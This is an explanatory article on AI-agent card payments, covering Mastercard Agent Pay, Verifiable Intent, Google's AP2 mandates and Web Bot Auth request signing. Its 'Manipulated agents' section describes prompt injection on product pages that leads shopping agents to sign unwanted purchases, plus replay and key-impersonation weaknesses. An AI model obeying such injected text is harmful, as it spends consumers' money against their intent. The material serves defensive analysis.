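The bank transfer is 70 cents cheaper, which is exactly what the issuer, the network and the acquirer together keep after the issuer pays the rewards. An agent that takes the instruction literally should pay by bank transfer instead of by card.

It's doubtful that the consumer would want this. For 70 cents, the agent has given up several weeks of free credit, any warranty cover that came with the card and the ability to dispute the charge with the card's issuer. In general, an agent should leave the card only if

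discount > lost rewards + value of the lost benefits

The agent can calculate the rewards, but only the consumer knows what the card's other benefits are worth. They may be worth very little for a $139.50 pair of shoes from a familiar store but a lot for a $2,000 bicycle from an unfamiliar one.

The card can also be the expensive option. A consumer who carries a balance at 24% a year pays about $2.79 in interest on the shoes in the first month, which wipes out the reward. Fourez suggests that AI should consider the consumer's finances when it recommends a card. That makes sense here, but it means giving the agent much more private information than it needs to buy shoes.

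The best approach is probably for the platform to ask the consumer once. It could show both prices, explain what the cheaper method lacks and save the answer as a rule, such as "use my card unless another method saves at least $5". If the consumer then pays by bank transfer, the agent has followed the consumer's choice, even though Mastercard earns nothing from the purchase.

### Consumer choice and Mastercard's own interest

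Mastercard's executives argue for keeping the chosen card mainly on grounds of trust. Fourez told PYMNTS that people have to gain confidence through use before they will let agents pay for them. A familiar card plausibly makes that easier, since its owner already knows how to freeze it and whom to call about a strange charge. Mastercard told Sataua that "the protections you value in a card purchase today would be the same" when an agent pays, but did not say who would be responsible if the agent ignored its instructions.

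One objection is that keeping consumers on their existing cards also keeps their spending on Mastercard's network. Phil Bruno, chief strategy and growth officer at the payments company ACI Worldwide, told Sataua that the card companies' efforts are "a land grab for infrastructure standards". He argued that if they set the standards, they could keep the commerce for decades. ACI sells software for both card and bank-to-bank payments, so it has its own stake in the outcome.

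Still, Mastercard's statements to investors support Bruno's view of its incentives. In July, chief executive Michael Miebach told analysts that agentic commerce "leads to incremental transactions and even more opportunity for our services", according to the transcript in StatementDog's *萬事達 (MA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Earlier in the year, Miebach had said that agents might add transactions by spreading one shopper's basket over many merchants, Digital Transactions (2026) reported. For example, buying shoes, socks and a water bottle from three stores takes three card payments instead of one.

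Revenue from the payment network rose 11% in the third quarter, helped by growth in transactions and higher volumes and prices, according to Morningstar's *Mastercard 3Q Profit Rises on Payment Network, Services Growth* (2026). Tokens also help Mastercard sell services. Miebach said in July that the company attaches services to tokens, and that about 60% of its services revenue is linked to the network. Mastercard therefore has a reason to prefer a payment made with an agentic token even to an ordinary payment on the same card.

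Mastercard probably wants agents to use the consumer's own card because of the banks that issue its cards. These banks are Mastercard's customers, choose which network's cards to issue, and would lose interchange if platforms moved shoppers to prepaid cards from other issuers. When it launched Agent Pay in 2025, Mastercard told banks that tokenized credentials would keep card issuers "at the forefront" of the technology. Self-interest explains less of this preference, because the network also earns fees if the platform's prepaid card is a Mastercard.

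Mastercard's best answer to the accusation that it is protecting cards is that it also supports other payment methods. Mastercard (2026) says that Agent Pay for Machines, its service for small automated payments between programs, works with payment types "from cards to stablecoins". Stablecoins are digital coins designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. In July, Miebach described them as another way to "enable choice" for customers and cardholders.

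That answer is more convincing when software buys data than when a person buys shoes. On the same call, Miebach said stablecoins have "no problem to solve" in payments from people to merchants. Supporting more payment types gives Mastercard more ways to earn fees, but that is different from helping an agent find a cheaper payment that avoids Mastercard. If consumer choice is the principle, the agent should be free to offer that payment too, and to show the consumer how much it saves and which protections it lacks.

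## Recording what the consumer allowed the agent to buy

A valid agentic token shows that a registered agent is paying within the token's limits, but it doesn't show what the consumer wanted to buy. An agent could use a valid token to buy a tent for a consumer who wanted running shoes. Mastercard concedes in its May 2026 report, *Encoding trust & control in the agentic world*, that credentials can be valid "but still misaligned with intent".

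Somebody has to compare the consumer's mandate with the purchase to find that the agent wasn't allowed to buy the tent. In Basis Theory's system, Basis Theory and Mastercard hold the mandate, so a store or an issuer would have to trust their account of what it contains.

Verifiable Intent is meant to let everyone involved in a payment check the mandate for themselves. Fourez (2026) introduced it on 5 March in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, and Mastercard published the specification and sample code the same day.

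### Three linked credentials

The scheme relies on digital signatures. Each signer signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the signer's public key. If somebody alters a signed document, the check fails.

According to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), the public summary of the specification, a purchase that an agent completes alone involves three credentials:

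- L1 ties the consumer to a card. The credential provider, which might be a digital wallet, signs it. It contains the consumer's email address, the card's last four digits and the public key of the consumer's device, and it lasts about a year.
- L2 contains the mandate. The consumer's device signs it. It sets the limits on the purchase and includes the agent's public key, and it lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
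- L3 describes the actual purchase. The agent signs it, and it lasts about five minutes. It comes in two parts, with the payment details for the network and the checkout details for the merchant.

In outline:

L1 = sign(provider's key; card details, device's public key)

L2 = sign(device's key; limits, agent's public key)

L3 = sign(agent's key; final purchase)

Each credential contains the key for checking the next one. To check the shoe purchase, a network starts with the provider's public key, which it already trusts, and uses it to check L1. It then uses the device's key from L1 to check L2, and the agent's key from L2 to check L3. If all three checks pass, the agent that signed for the shoes is the one the consumer's device approved.

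A thief who copies L2 can't spend with it, because only the agent has the private key needed to sign L3. The platform also can't raise the limit from $150 to $500 after the consumer has signed. Both parts of L3 contain the same hash, a short code computed from the checkout that changes if anyone edits the order. This stops an agent from attaching the payment for the shoes to an order for something else.

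Mastercard's specification does not cover how consumers are enrolled or how keys are handled. If a thief enrolled a stolen card on their own phone, every later signature would be valid, so the chain of signatures still depends on the cardholder checks at sign-up.

### What each party sees

A mandate can reveal a lot about a shopper, including how much they are willing to pay. Verifiable Intent limits this with selective disclosure, which lets the holder of a signed credential show some of its fields and hide the rest. *SD-JWT-based Verifiable Digital Credentials (SD-JWT VC)* (Terbu, Fett and Campbell, 2026) defines a format for credentials that can work this way.

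In place of each hidden field, the signed document contains a hash:

hash = H(random value, field name, field value)

To reveal a field, the agent sends its contents and the random value. The recipient recalculates the hash and looks for it in the signed document. If the hash didn't include the random value, a store could hash its competitors' names and see which ones matched.

For the running shoes, the store sees its own entry in the list of permitted stores but not the names of the other two. It sees the order but not the $150 limit, which goes to the network in the payment part of the mandate. A store that knew the limit could raise its price from $139.50 to $150.

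The network sees the amount, the store and the card, but not the item being bought. When the issuer approves the payment, it is therefore no better able than before to tell whether the agent is buying shoes or a tent. The store has to compare the item with what the consumer allowed.

### Purchases with and without final confirmation

Verifiable Intent has two modes. In immediate mode, the consumer reviews the final basket and signs it. L2 contains the actual item and price, expires after about 15 minutes and includes no agent key. There is no L3, because the agent only passes the signed order along. Mastercard gives the example of buying three tennis balls for $5.99.

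In autonomous mode, the consumer sets limits and may be asleep when the agent buys. In Mastercard's example, the consumer allows the agent to buy a racket and some balls for under $300 from a particular store. This mode uses all three credentials.

Immediate mode produces much better evidence because the consumer has seen the shoes, but the consumer has to be available when the agent finds them. Basis Theory's procedure is somewhere in between, because the consumer confirms a description and a limit rather than the exact basket.

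In autonomous mode, the consumer also would not need a separate mandate for each shoe store, because a Verifiable Intent mandate can list several approved merchants under one limit.

Fourez writes that when an agent buys something without the consumer present, the merchant can assess whether the purchase needs further confirmation before completing it.

### How the scheme fits Google's protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, defines how agents, merchants and payment companies exchange mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the credential provider, the merchant's processor and, where necessary, the card network. Both start "open", meaning they contain limits, and become "closed"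 once they refer to a specific order.

The two schemes line up closely:

| Event | AP2 | Verifiable Intent |
|---|---|---|
| The consumer sets limits and leaves | Open checkout and payment mandates | L2, with limits and the agent's key |
| The agent completes the purchase | Closed mandates, which the agent signs | L3, in two parts |
| The consumer confirms the final basket | Closed mandates, with no open ones | L2, with the final item and price |

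AP2 and Verifiable Intent are now with the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Its chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, says AP2 defines how intent is created and shared, while Verifiable Intent defines how it is proven. The division is less clear in the documents, because AP2 has its own signed credentials and rules for checking them.

Verifiable Intent and AP2 also differ over who signs. In Verifiable Intent, the consumer's device signs L2. AP2 allows this but also lets the agent platform sign with its own key after showing the consumer a confirmation screen. The screen must run on ordinary code, and the platform must keep the AI model away from the signing key. Otherwise, a hijacked model could show the consumer one item and sign for another. Even with those precautions, a store that accepts the platform's signature must trust the platform's claim that the consumer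 agreed.

The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced on 28 April that its Payments Technical Working Group would develop specifications from both contributions. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group. Visa's involvement matters because stores might not bother to check mandates at all if Mastercard and Visa used different kinds. A second group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how people delegate tasks to agents. FIDO said in April that work had begun, but it described the two contributions as a starting point, so their fields and rules could still change.

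Stores would probably encounter mandates through a broader shopping standard such as Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which agents and stores use to exchange product and order details. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* describes an extension that adds mandates to the protocol's checkout. Agent platforms declare in their profiles whether they support the extension.

### Whether Agent Pay uses Verifiable Intent yet

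In March, Fourez promised to integrate Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay "in the coming months". There is little public evidence that this has happened. Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, the most advanced part of its guide for stores, lists Verifiable Intent among protocols and products that are "now live or in advanced standardization", so it may be live or still being standardized.

In the guide's sample checkout, the store must compare the basket with an intent that the platform has registered with Mastercard. The intent includes an identifier from Mastercard, the agent's summary of the consumer's instructions, the items, the merchants, the total and an expiry time. It has no field for the three signed credentials, but Mastercard labels the sample conceptual, so the omission isn't conclusive.

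Agent Pay uses some kind of mandate, since Basis Theory's customers confirm mandates in Mastercard's window. It is unclear whether that confirmation creates the signed chain of L1, L2 and L3. The specification was still a version 0.1 draft in April. A developer who expects to rely on the signatures should ask Mastercard whether an Agent Pay purchase produces them.

### The running-shoe mandate, field by field

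The table below shows the running-shoe request as a mandate. The field names come from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which gives an exact rule for checking each field.

| Instruction | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of running shoes | `checkout.line_items` | Quantity 1, from a list of acceptable product codes |
| From one of three stores | `checkout.allowed_merchants` | The three stores |
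| Pay only those stores | `payment.allowed_payees` | The same three stores |
| At most $150, including delivery | `payment.amount_range` | Currency USD, maximum 15000 |
| Use the 2% card | `payment.allowed_payment_instruments` | That card only |
| Pay only for this order | `payment.reference` | Hash of the open checkout mandate |
| Only this agent may buy | `cnf` | The agent's public key |
| Buy by midnight | `exp` | The expiry time |

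Delivery doesn't need a separate field because the limit applies to the final amount. The maximum is 15000 because AP2 counts in cents. However, one example in AP2's documentation gives a limit as 100.50, as if the unit were dollars. A developer who copied that format and entered 150.00 could end up with a limit of $1.50. The opposite mistake, reading 15000 as dollars, would let the agent spend a hundred times what the consumer allowed.

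Now suppose that the agent tries three purchases:

| Check | $139.50 at a named store | $151 at a named store | $120 at another store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the product and quantity right? | Yes | Yes | Only if the store uses a listed product code |
| Is the store on the list? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is the amount at most 15000 cents? | Yes, 13950 | No, 15100 | Yes, 12000 |
| Is it the right card? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
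| Result | The agent gets a payment credential | Refused | Refused |

The $139.50 purchase satisfies the mandate, but the issuer can still decline it, for example because the consumer has reached the credit limit. The basket also has to match exactly. If the store added a $5 pair of socks, the total would still be under $150, but the purchase would fail the item check.

If the limit is $150 and the total is $151, the store won't block the purchase, because it checks only the items and whether it is on the consumer's list of allowed stores. The credential provider checks the total before it releases a payment credential. Many consumers would happily pay the extra dollar, but the agent still has to ask them.

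The $120 purchase shows why the list of stores appears in both the checkout mandate and the payment mandate. AP2 requires the merchant to check the checkout mandate, but a store that isn't on the list loses a sale if it does so honestly. The credential provider and the network check the list in the payment mandate, and neither loses that sale. A developer who left the list out of the payment mandate would be relying mainly on the unlisted store to turn the agent away. The consumer may be missing a bargain, so a good agent would tell them about the cheaper pair and ask whether to buy it.

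Hiding the limit from the store is difficult because AP2 lets a merchant act as its own processor, and the processor checks the payment mandate. A large retailer that handles its own payments might therefore see that the consumer would pay up to $150.

The two schemes may also differ in the limits they can express. AP2's documentation defines ten types of limit, while Pico (2026), in *Mastercard Just Open-Sourced the L3 Authorization Layer*, counts eight in Verifiable Intent. Under AP2's rules, anyone who checks a mandate must treat an unfamiliar limit as failed. This is the safe choice, but a new type of limit will block purchases until the companies that check mandates update their software.

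### Wrong purchases that fit the mandate

Because all these checks compare the purchase with the mandate, they can't detect a mandate that differs from what the consumer had in mind. In AP2, the agent works out what the consumer wants and drafts the mandate, but the protocol doesn't specify how. As a safeguard, the agent has to repeat its understanding back to the consumer, who then approves it. If the agent puts a pair of hiking boots on the list of acceptable shoes and the consumer doesn't notice, the agent can buy the boots and every later check will pass.

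Software can also enforce only some of the fields in Verifiable Intent. According to its summary, amount, payee and merchant are enforceable, while descriptive fields such as product name, brand, color and size are only informational, so a $139.50 pair in the wrong size would satisfy the enforceable fields.

Product codes can make a mandate more specific. A sample code in AP2's documentation identifies a particular sneaker in women's size 9, so a mandate that lists only that code rules out other sizes. But the agent has to know the codes before the consumer signs. This works well if it has already found four suitable pairs and is waiting for a price to drop, but not for a request such as "any decent running shoes that go on sale this month", because nobody knows yet which shoes will qualify. The platform then has to leave out the list, so the mandate also permits unrelated products such as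 the tent.

AP2's own examples include such an instruction, in which a consumer asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. Software can easily check the number of tickets and the price, but none of AP2's standard fields expresses "close to the main stage". AP2 lets a merchant call the consumer back if it is unsure it can meet the request. A merchant about to complete a sale has little reason to do so, although it might want to avoid a return or a dispute.

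Mastercard warns in its May report that "poorly defined rules can produce unintended outcomes" and that overly rigid ones undermine the benefits of delegating. The same report mentions a viral video in which somebody manipulates an agent into agreeing to pay $400 for a loaf of bread. A spending limit would prevent this purchase only if it were below $400, so a consumer who gave an agent $500 for the weekly groceries would have allowed it.

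More detailed mandates would catch more of these mistakes. A draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, proposes a separate set of "environment" conditions alongside Verifiable Intent's rules on what an agent may buy and how it may pay. But the consumer would have to read and approve each extra condition, and people who don't read terms of service probably won't read a 20-line mandate either.

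### Manipulated agents

An attacker can also make an agent buy the wrong thing through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a product page. The AI model follows the instructions as if they came from the consumer, and the agent then signs for the attacker's preferred purchase with its own genuine key.

AP2's documentation assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every AI model in the system as a potential attacker. AP2 relies on the mandate to limit the damage. Whatever the agent has read, it can't get a payment credential for a purchase that breaks the consumer's limits.

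For the running shoes, the loss should be at most $150 if the agent can use the mandate only once. A hijacked agent might try to sign for a $150 order at each of the three stores, totaling $450. AP2 makes the shopping agent's software responsible for not signing a second order until it has proof that the first one failed. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping orders, but AP2 doesn't require them to. A developer should check whether the credential provider rejects them.

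Losses can also add up across many consumers, even when each consumer's loss is limited. Suppose a seller tricks agents into buying its $149 shoes instead of a similar pair at $139.50, without any agent breaking its mandate. Each consumer loses $9.50 and may never notice, but over 10,000 purchases the losses total $95,000.

Researchers who have studied AP2 agree that its weak point comes before the signature. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a January study that used prompt injection against the protocol's earlier version, concludes that AP2 gives strong guarantees about what an agent executes but doesn't constrain how the agent reaches its decisions. Google has since revised the protocol, and Aviv (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, found that version 0.2 fixes some of the earlier problems. But valid signatures still don't ensure that a purchase reflects the consumer's intent if somebody has manipulated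 the information the agent relied on.

Aviv's analysis covers four types of attacker with six goals between them, 18 possible capabilities and 11 places where they could interfere. These numbers measure how thorough the analysis was, but not how often an attack on a real shopping agent would succeed, which is what a bank or platform would most like to know.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (September 2026) criticizes Verifiable Intent as proof after the event that helps with disputes but doesn't prevent anything. This seems too harsh, because Mastercard's specification calls for checks on the amount and the merchant at the time of purchase, which would stop the purchase of the $151 shoes and the purchase from the unlisted store. The criticism is fair for the tent, at least when the mandate contains no product codes.

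The same study describes another proposal, ZTRV, which uses a one-time random number to tie each mandate to a single use in a particular context. This adds only about 3.8 milliseconds, so preventing reuse need not slow a checkout. But ZTRV's designers say manipulation through the meaning of a text is an open problem for them too.

Ordinary software bugs are a separate risk. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports 14 vulnerabilities in the sample Python code for AP2 version 0.2. The researchers confirmed one on a running merchant server, which responded to a client that had not proved its identity, and demonstrated the others by analyzing the code. These findings don't show that Google's or Mastercard's live systems have the same flaws, but developers often start from sample code, and some will copy its flaws.

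The study attributes three of the vulnerabilities to the protocol's design, which would leave every implementation exposed. One is that AP2 doesn't enforce limits on who receives the money. This seems to conflict with AP2's documentation, which requires the payee to be on the mandate's list, but a mandate may be able to omit the list. The study also uses the older version's names for AP2's mandates, so it may not match the current documentation in every respect. Either way, a developer should include the list and test that a payment to an unlisted store fails.

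Mastercard claims only that Verifiable Intent provides evidence that an agent's actions "were within the scope delegated by a human user". The specification explicitly excludes dispute resolution. According to Pico, the specification leaves room in section 9.2 for information about an agent's trustworthiness but doesn't say how to judge it. Pico is promoting a product to fill that gap, but its point is sound, because a valid mandate shows that the consumer gave an agent permission, and that agent may still be badly designed or easily fooled.

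This promise is narrower than the one in Mastercard's March announcement, where Fourez asked how anyone can know that an agent is doing "exactly what we asked — and nothing more". An agent can stay within a mandate's formal terms and still buy something the consumer believed was off limits. Mastercard's May report lists the question of who is liable in that case among the risks that could stall adoption.

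## Recognizing the agent at the merchant's site

An agent with a valid token and a signed mandate may still be unable to buy the shoes because the store's website blocks it. Stores run defenses against bots, programs that visit websites automatically, because some bots copy prices, buy up limited stock for resale, or try stolen passwords on the login page. A shopping agent is also an automated visitor, so the same defenses can block a genuine customer's $139.50 purchase.

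Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* argues that without a standard way to identify agents, stores must either block agents' purchases or accept serious risks from agents they can't verify.

### Why the usual signs fail

Many stores judge visitors by their network address. This works poorly for agents because they often run on rented cloud servers, where addresses change frequently and both good and bad visitors can rent from the same company.

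The browser's name is even weaker evidence. A web request can include a line of text, the User-Agent, that names the visitor's software, but a bot can put any name there. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that honest agents also have a reason to use an ordinary browser's name, since some sites may not display properly otherwise.

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easier for people than for software. It can't distinguish a customer's agent from a malicious bot, because both are software. Mastercard warns that login codes can block legitimate agents too.

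### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a proposed internet standard by which an automated visitor signs its web requests to prove who it is. It builds on RFC 9421, a finished standard from February 2024 for signing web requests. For the running shoes, it would work like this:

1. The agent platform creates a private key and a matching public key. Once Mastercard has certified the agent, the public key goes into Mastercard's key directory, a list of keys at a public web address.
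2. The agent requests the page for the shoes. Its software signs the store's domain name and the page's path, along with some details about the signature itself.
3. The agent sends the request with three extra headers, which are lines of data that accompany a web request. `Signature-Agent` gives the address of the key directory. `Signature-Input` lists what the agent signed, and `Signature` contains the result.
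4. The store looks up the public key in the directory. It keeps a copy, so it doesn't have to fetch the key again for every page.
5. The store checks the signature, the times and whether it has seen this request before.

In outline:

signature = sign(agent's key; domain, path, created, expires, key ID, nonce, tag)

The key ID is a hash of the public key, and the store uses it to find the right key in the directory. The nonce is a random value that the agent uses only once. The tag identifies the type of signature, and Mastercard's agents set it to `Agent-pay-auth`.

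The times and the nonce protect against replay, in which somebody copies a signed request and sends it again. Mastercard tells stores to make three checks:

- created ≤ now ≤ expires
- expires − created ≤ 480 seconds
- the nonce has not appeared in the past 8 minutes

The store has to keep each nonce for at least as long as it accepts the signature. If it accepted signatures for an hour but kept nonces for only 8 minutes, a copied request would work again for the remaining 52 minutes. The store also has to check and record the nonce in a single operation. Mastercard's sample code checks the nonce first and records it only after verifying the signature, so two copies of a request that arrive at the same moment could both be accepted.

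The current draft also lets an agent leave the URL path out of what it signs. A signature from the shoe page would then also work at the checkout, with any order attached, until it expires. Noqta's *Verify AI Agent Traffic in Next.js with Web Bot Auth* (2026), a tutorial for developers, therefore advises treating the signature as evidence of the sender's identity and never as permission for the request.

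A valid signature shows only that the signer holds a key from a particular directory. Meunier and Major write that it doesn't establish who operates an agent or whether the agent is benign. Anyone can set up a directory, so a bot could publish its own key, label its requests `Agent-pay-auth` and produce valid signatures. The store must also check that the key came from Mastercard's directory, because the signature's usefulness depends on Mastercard's vetting.

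The protocol has no way to revoke a stolen key, so the platform can only remove it from the directory and wait for stores to refresh their copies. If stores keep copies for a day, a thief could impersonate the agent for up to a day after the platform removes the key.

### Visa's version

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses the same signing standard. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes checking the signature as the merchant's main task. The merchant or its infrastructure provider checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The agent can also send payment details and indicate whether the consumer has an account with the merchant.

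For a store, the main practical difference between Visa's and Mastercard's agent signatures is the tag. Visa's agents use `agent-browser-auth` while looking at products and `agent-payer-auth` at checkout, whereas Mastercard's use `Agent-pay-auth` for both. A store can refuse a Visa browsing signature at checkout, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen one. With Mastercard's tag, the store has to rely on the signed path to tell browsing from checkout.

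### Verifying at the delivery network or in the store's own code

Many stores use a content delivery network (CDN), a company whose servers sit between shoppers and the store's own servers. Mastercard recommends having the CDN verify signatures, and lists Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly among those that support this. The store changes a setting instead of writing code, and the CDN can stop bad requests before they reach the store. It can also fetch a directory once and use it for many stores.

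The shoe store can set more specific rules if it verifies signatures in its own code. It could accept a signature without a nonce on a product page, where a replay does little harm, but require a nonce at checkout.

The store has to get the details of verification right. The visitor supplies the address in `Signature-Agent`, so an attacker could enter that of one of the store's internal machines and make the store's server contact it. The code in Noqta's tutorial prevents this by fetching keys only from a short list of approved directories. The tutorial also reports that OpenAI published its keys' validity dates in seconds and Cloudflare's research team in milliseconds, so code that expects one unit will wrongly reject keys that use the other. The documentation for a common verification library, reproduced in Pkg Stats' *web-bot-auth*, warns that nobody has audited the software.

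Most stores should probably let the CDN verify the signature and pass the result to their own code in a header, so that the checkout can identify the agent. The CDN has to delete that header from incoming requests before adding its own. Otherwise, a bot could mark itself as verified.

Stores should also be careful about how much access they grant an agent based on its signature. Cloudflare planned a ready-made rule that lets agents registered with Visa or Mastercard bypass its other bot protection and firewall rules, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare partners with Visa and Mastercard to secure AI agent shopping*. The rule would make agents easy to admit, but a registered agent can malfunction or fall victim to prompt injection, so stores should still limit how many requests each agent can make.

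### What happens if a merchant copies Mastercard's example

Mastercard's guide for stores includes a sample signed request and sample code for checking one, but the code doesn't work with the sample request. These errors were still in the guide on 29 November 2026.

The sample request has a Mastercard tag, but the code accepts only Visa's two tags. The request is valid for 3,600 seconds, but the code rejects any validity period over 480 seconds. The request is also dated 1 January 2025, so it expired long ago.

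Suppose the shoe store's developer copies the code and uses the sample request to test it, fixing each problem as it appears:

| What the developer has fixed so far | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The code probably won't run, because it uses library functions that the library's documentation doesn't mention |
| Replaced the missing functions | "Invalid or missing tag" |
| Added Mastercard's tag | "Signature expired or not yet valid" |
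| Moved both times to today, an hour apart | "Signature validity window too large" |
| Shortened the hour to 8 minutes | Probably "Public key not found" |

Supplying the key by hand would only change the last message to "Invalid signature". The sample's key ID, times and signature are identical to those in a test example in the IETF draft, and the nonce differs only in the case of one letter. But that signature was made for a different domain and tag, so it can't be valid for Mastercard's request.

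The developer should not add the sample's key to the store's trusted keys to make the test pass. The library's documentation includes the private half of this test key, so anyone could use it to sign requests that the store would accept. Meunier and Major's draft bans test keys from live systems.

The wrong tags are the most serious problem for live sales. Real agents' signatures may expire in less than 8 minutes, but a store that copied the code would reject every request with Mastercard's tag, even if it was correctly signed. The store would then treat a registered Mastercard agent like any other bot, perhaps by showing it a CAPTCHA, while recognizing Visa's agents. Somebody may have written the code for Visa's protocol and never adapted it. A developer who worked from the checklist in the same guide would avoid the problem, because it lists all three tags.

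The fix is to add `Agent-pay-auth`, with the capital A, and to accept each network's tags only with keys from that network's directory. A developer should then create a new key and test the code with requests that should fail as well as one that should pass. Otherwise a store could easily miss the error, because Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* puts the instructions for signature checks in Level 1 but the tests for them in Level 2.

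A store that applied Mastercard's 8-minute limit to every agent would block some that follow the IETF draft. The draft recommends only that signatures last no more than 24 hours, and Mastercard's example of a request from ChatGPT's agent mode is valid for an hour.

### Agents that no network has registered

ChatGPT's agent mode signs its requests with a key from OpenAI's directory and the general tag `web-bot-auth`. A store can recognize the agent, although no card network has vouched for it. Open-source agents such as OpenClaw may provide no signature.

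Mastercard advises stores not to block agents just for being unregistered, which it compares to blocking mobile browsers in 2010. It recommends letting them browse freely and adding checks at checkout, such as a purchase limit or a code sent by email or text message. It still advises blocking agents that behave badly, such as by trying stolen passwords.

This advice is sensible for the shoe store, because an agent reading a product page does little harm and blocking it guarantees that the store won't make the sale. But some of the suggested checks assume that a person will complete them. In *Before the music stops*, Ohanian and Fanning (2026) imagine an agent that reads its owner's email and books a business trip. Such an agent could read a confirmation code emailed by the store, so the check would show that the agent has access to the inbox, but not that the consumer approved the purchase.

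Mastercard's advice has changed since October 2025, when Fourez described using Web Bot Auth to admit approved agents "while blocking untrusted traffic", but its checklist is still strict with agents that sign. Under the checklist, a store blocks a request if it can't find the agent's key, but applies only its normal bot policy if the request has no signature. If a key directory went offline, a store could block honest agents that sign while admitting anonymous ones. Meunier and Major recommend a separate "unverified" result for these cases, which the store can weigh alongside other evidence.

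Signing also works poorly for agents that consumers run themselves. If every copy of an open-source agent shared one private key, anyone who downloaded the software could extract it. Giving each user a separate key would avoid this but would let stores track users from site to site. Web Bot Auth works best for companies that run agents on their own servers, so a missing signature will remain poor evidence of bad intent.

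### Card networks as gatekeepers

One objection to registration is that it lets card networks decide which agents can shop. Fourez wrote that Mastercard's framework "ensures only verified agents can initiate transactions". Stores might treat an agent as suspicious if its developer fails certification or can't spare the time for it.

According to PPC Land's *Mastercard bets future payments run through AI agents instead of people*, Mastercard wants any agent to be able to buy from any merchant. It presents this as an open alternative to walled gardens, where one platform controls both the agents and the transactions.

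Worldpay's *Agentic commerce needs trust layer no one owns* argues that an agent's approval under one of the schemes from Visa, Mastercard and Cloudflare doesn't carry over to the others, so merchants have to reconcile several private lists of approved agents. Worldpay sells its own scoring of agents' behavior across the merchants it serves, so it has a commercial reason to find the lists inadequate. But the problem is real for a store that wants to treat an agent the same way whichever card the customer uses.

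Networks can screen merchants as well. The Green Sheet, a payments trade publication, reported in August 2026 that membership in Visa's Agentic Directory determines whether agents on Visa's infrastructure will deal with a merchant. A store outside the directory could lose those sales even if it checks agents' signatures correctly.

Someone needs to vet agents, and few shoe stores could do it themselves. Card networks are a reasonable choice because they already set the rules for who can accept cards. Their power over agents depends mostly on how stores treat unregistered ones. Registration gets an agent a smoother checkout if stores follow Mastercard's advice, but it becomes a condition of shopping if they admit registered agents and block all other automated traffic. According to Mastercard's account of a March 2026 federal ruling in Amazon v. Perplexity, stores can also reject agents that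 consumers have authorized, although a store should check the case's later history before relying on the ruling.

An open standard could limit the card networks' power by letting stores recognize agents from any directory the stores trust. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a common format for agents to publish information about themselves. This would make unregistered agents easier to identify, but stores would still have to decide whether to believe what the agents publish.

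### The state of the standard

Web Bot Auth is not yet an internet standard. The IETF set up a working group for it in October 2025, and the group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) page. The draft is still in its first working-group version and expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group updates it. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, intend it to become a standard, but its details could change before it does.

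Mastercard's guide is out of date on this too. It names Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* as the main specification, but that is an earlier draft that has expired and never had formal standing at the IETF.

The current draft also differs from Mastercard's sample request in ways that could affect live agents. It requires agents to sign the `Signature-Agent` header, which the sample leaves unsigned, and to write that header in a newer format. Signatures must carry the tag `web-bot-auth`, and websites may discard those with any other tag. A CDN that strictly followed the draft could therefore ignore both Mastercard's and Visa's signatures unless it had added support for their tags.

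A web request can contain more than one signature, so agents could avoid this conflict by signing each request twice, once with the general tag and once with the network's. Until they do, a store should ask its CDN whether it accepts `Agent-pay-auth`.

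## Taking the token at checkout and preparing merchants and processors

Once the store's bot defenses let the agent through, it has to pay for the shoes at a checkout designed for people. The form has boxes for a card number, an expiry date and a three-digit security code. An agentic token has the same format as a card number, so it fits in the card number box, but a cryptogram is far too long for the security code box.

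Mastercard's workaround is the Dynamic Token Verification Code (DTVC), which its *Glossary* defines as a one-time security code for a token. Fourez uses the name more loosely, for a whole agentic token in a format that suits card fields. In the developer documentation, the token number stays the same across purchases and only the code changes. Mastercard tells companies in Agent Pay to use this method when the agent checks out as a guest and the store has a simple web form.

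### From the checkout form to the issuer

Mastercard's *Making Payments* describes the sequence for a shopper who copies the payment details into the form. With an agent filling in the form, the shoe purchase would go like this:

1. The platform tells Mastercard which linked card to use and asks for a one-time code. In Mastercard's sample request, it also gives the amount and the store's name and web address.
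2. Mastercard returns a token number, the token's expiry date and a DTVC.
3. The agent enters the token as the card number and the DTVC as the security code. It has to enter the token's expiry date, which can differ from the card's. In Mastercard's sample, the card expires in 2026 and the token in 2031.
4. The store's processor sends the network the same kind of message as for a typed card, with the $139.50 and the store's identity.
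5. Mastercard recognizes the number as a token. It checks the code and the token's limits, then looks up the real card number.
6. Mastercard forwards the request to the issuer and indicates whether it validated the code.
7. The issuer makes its usual decision, and the answer goes back the same way to the store, which shows the agent an order confirmation or an error. After an approval, Mastercard can also notify the platform, if the issuer supports its service for sharing transaction details.

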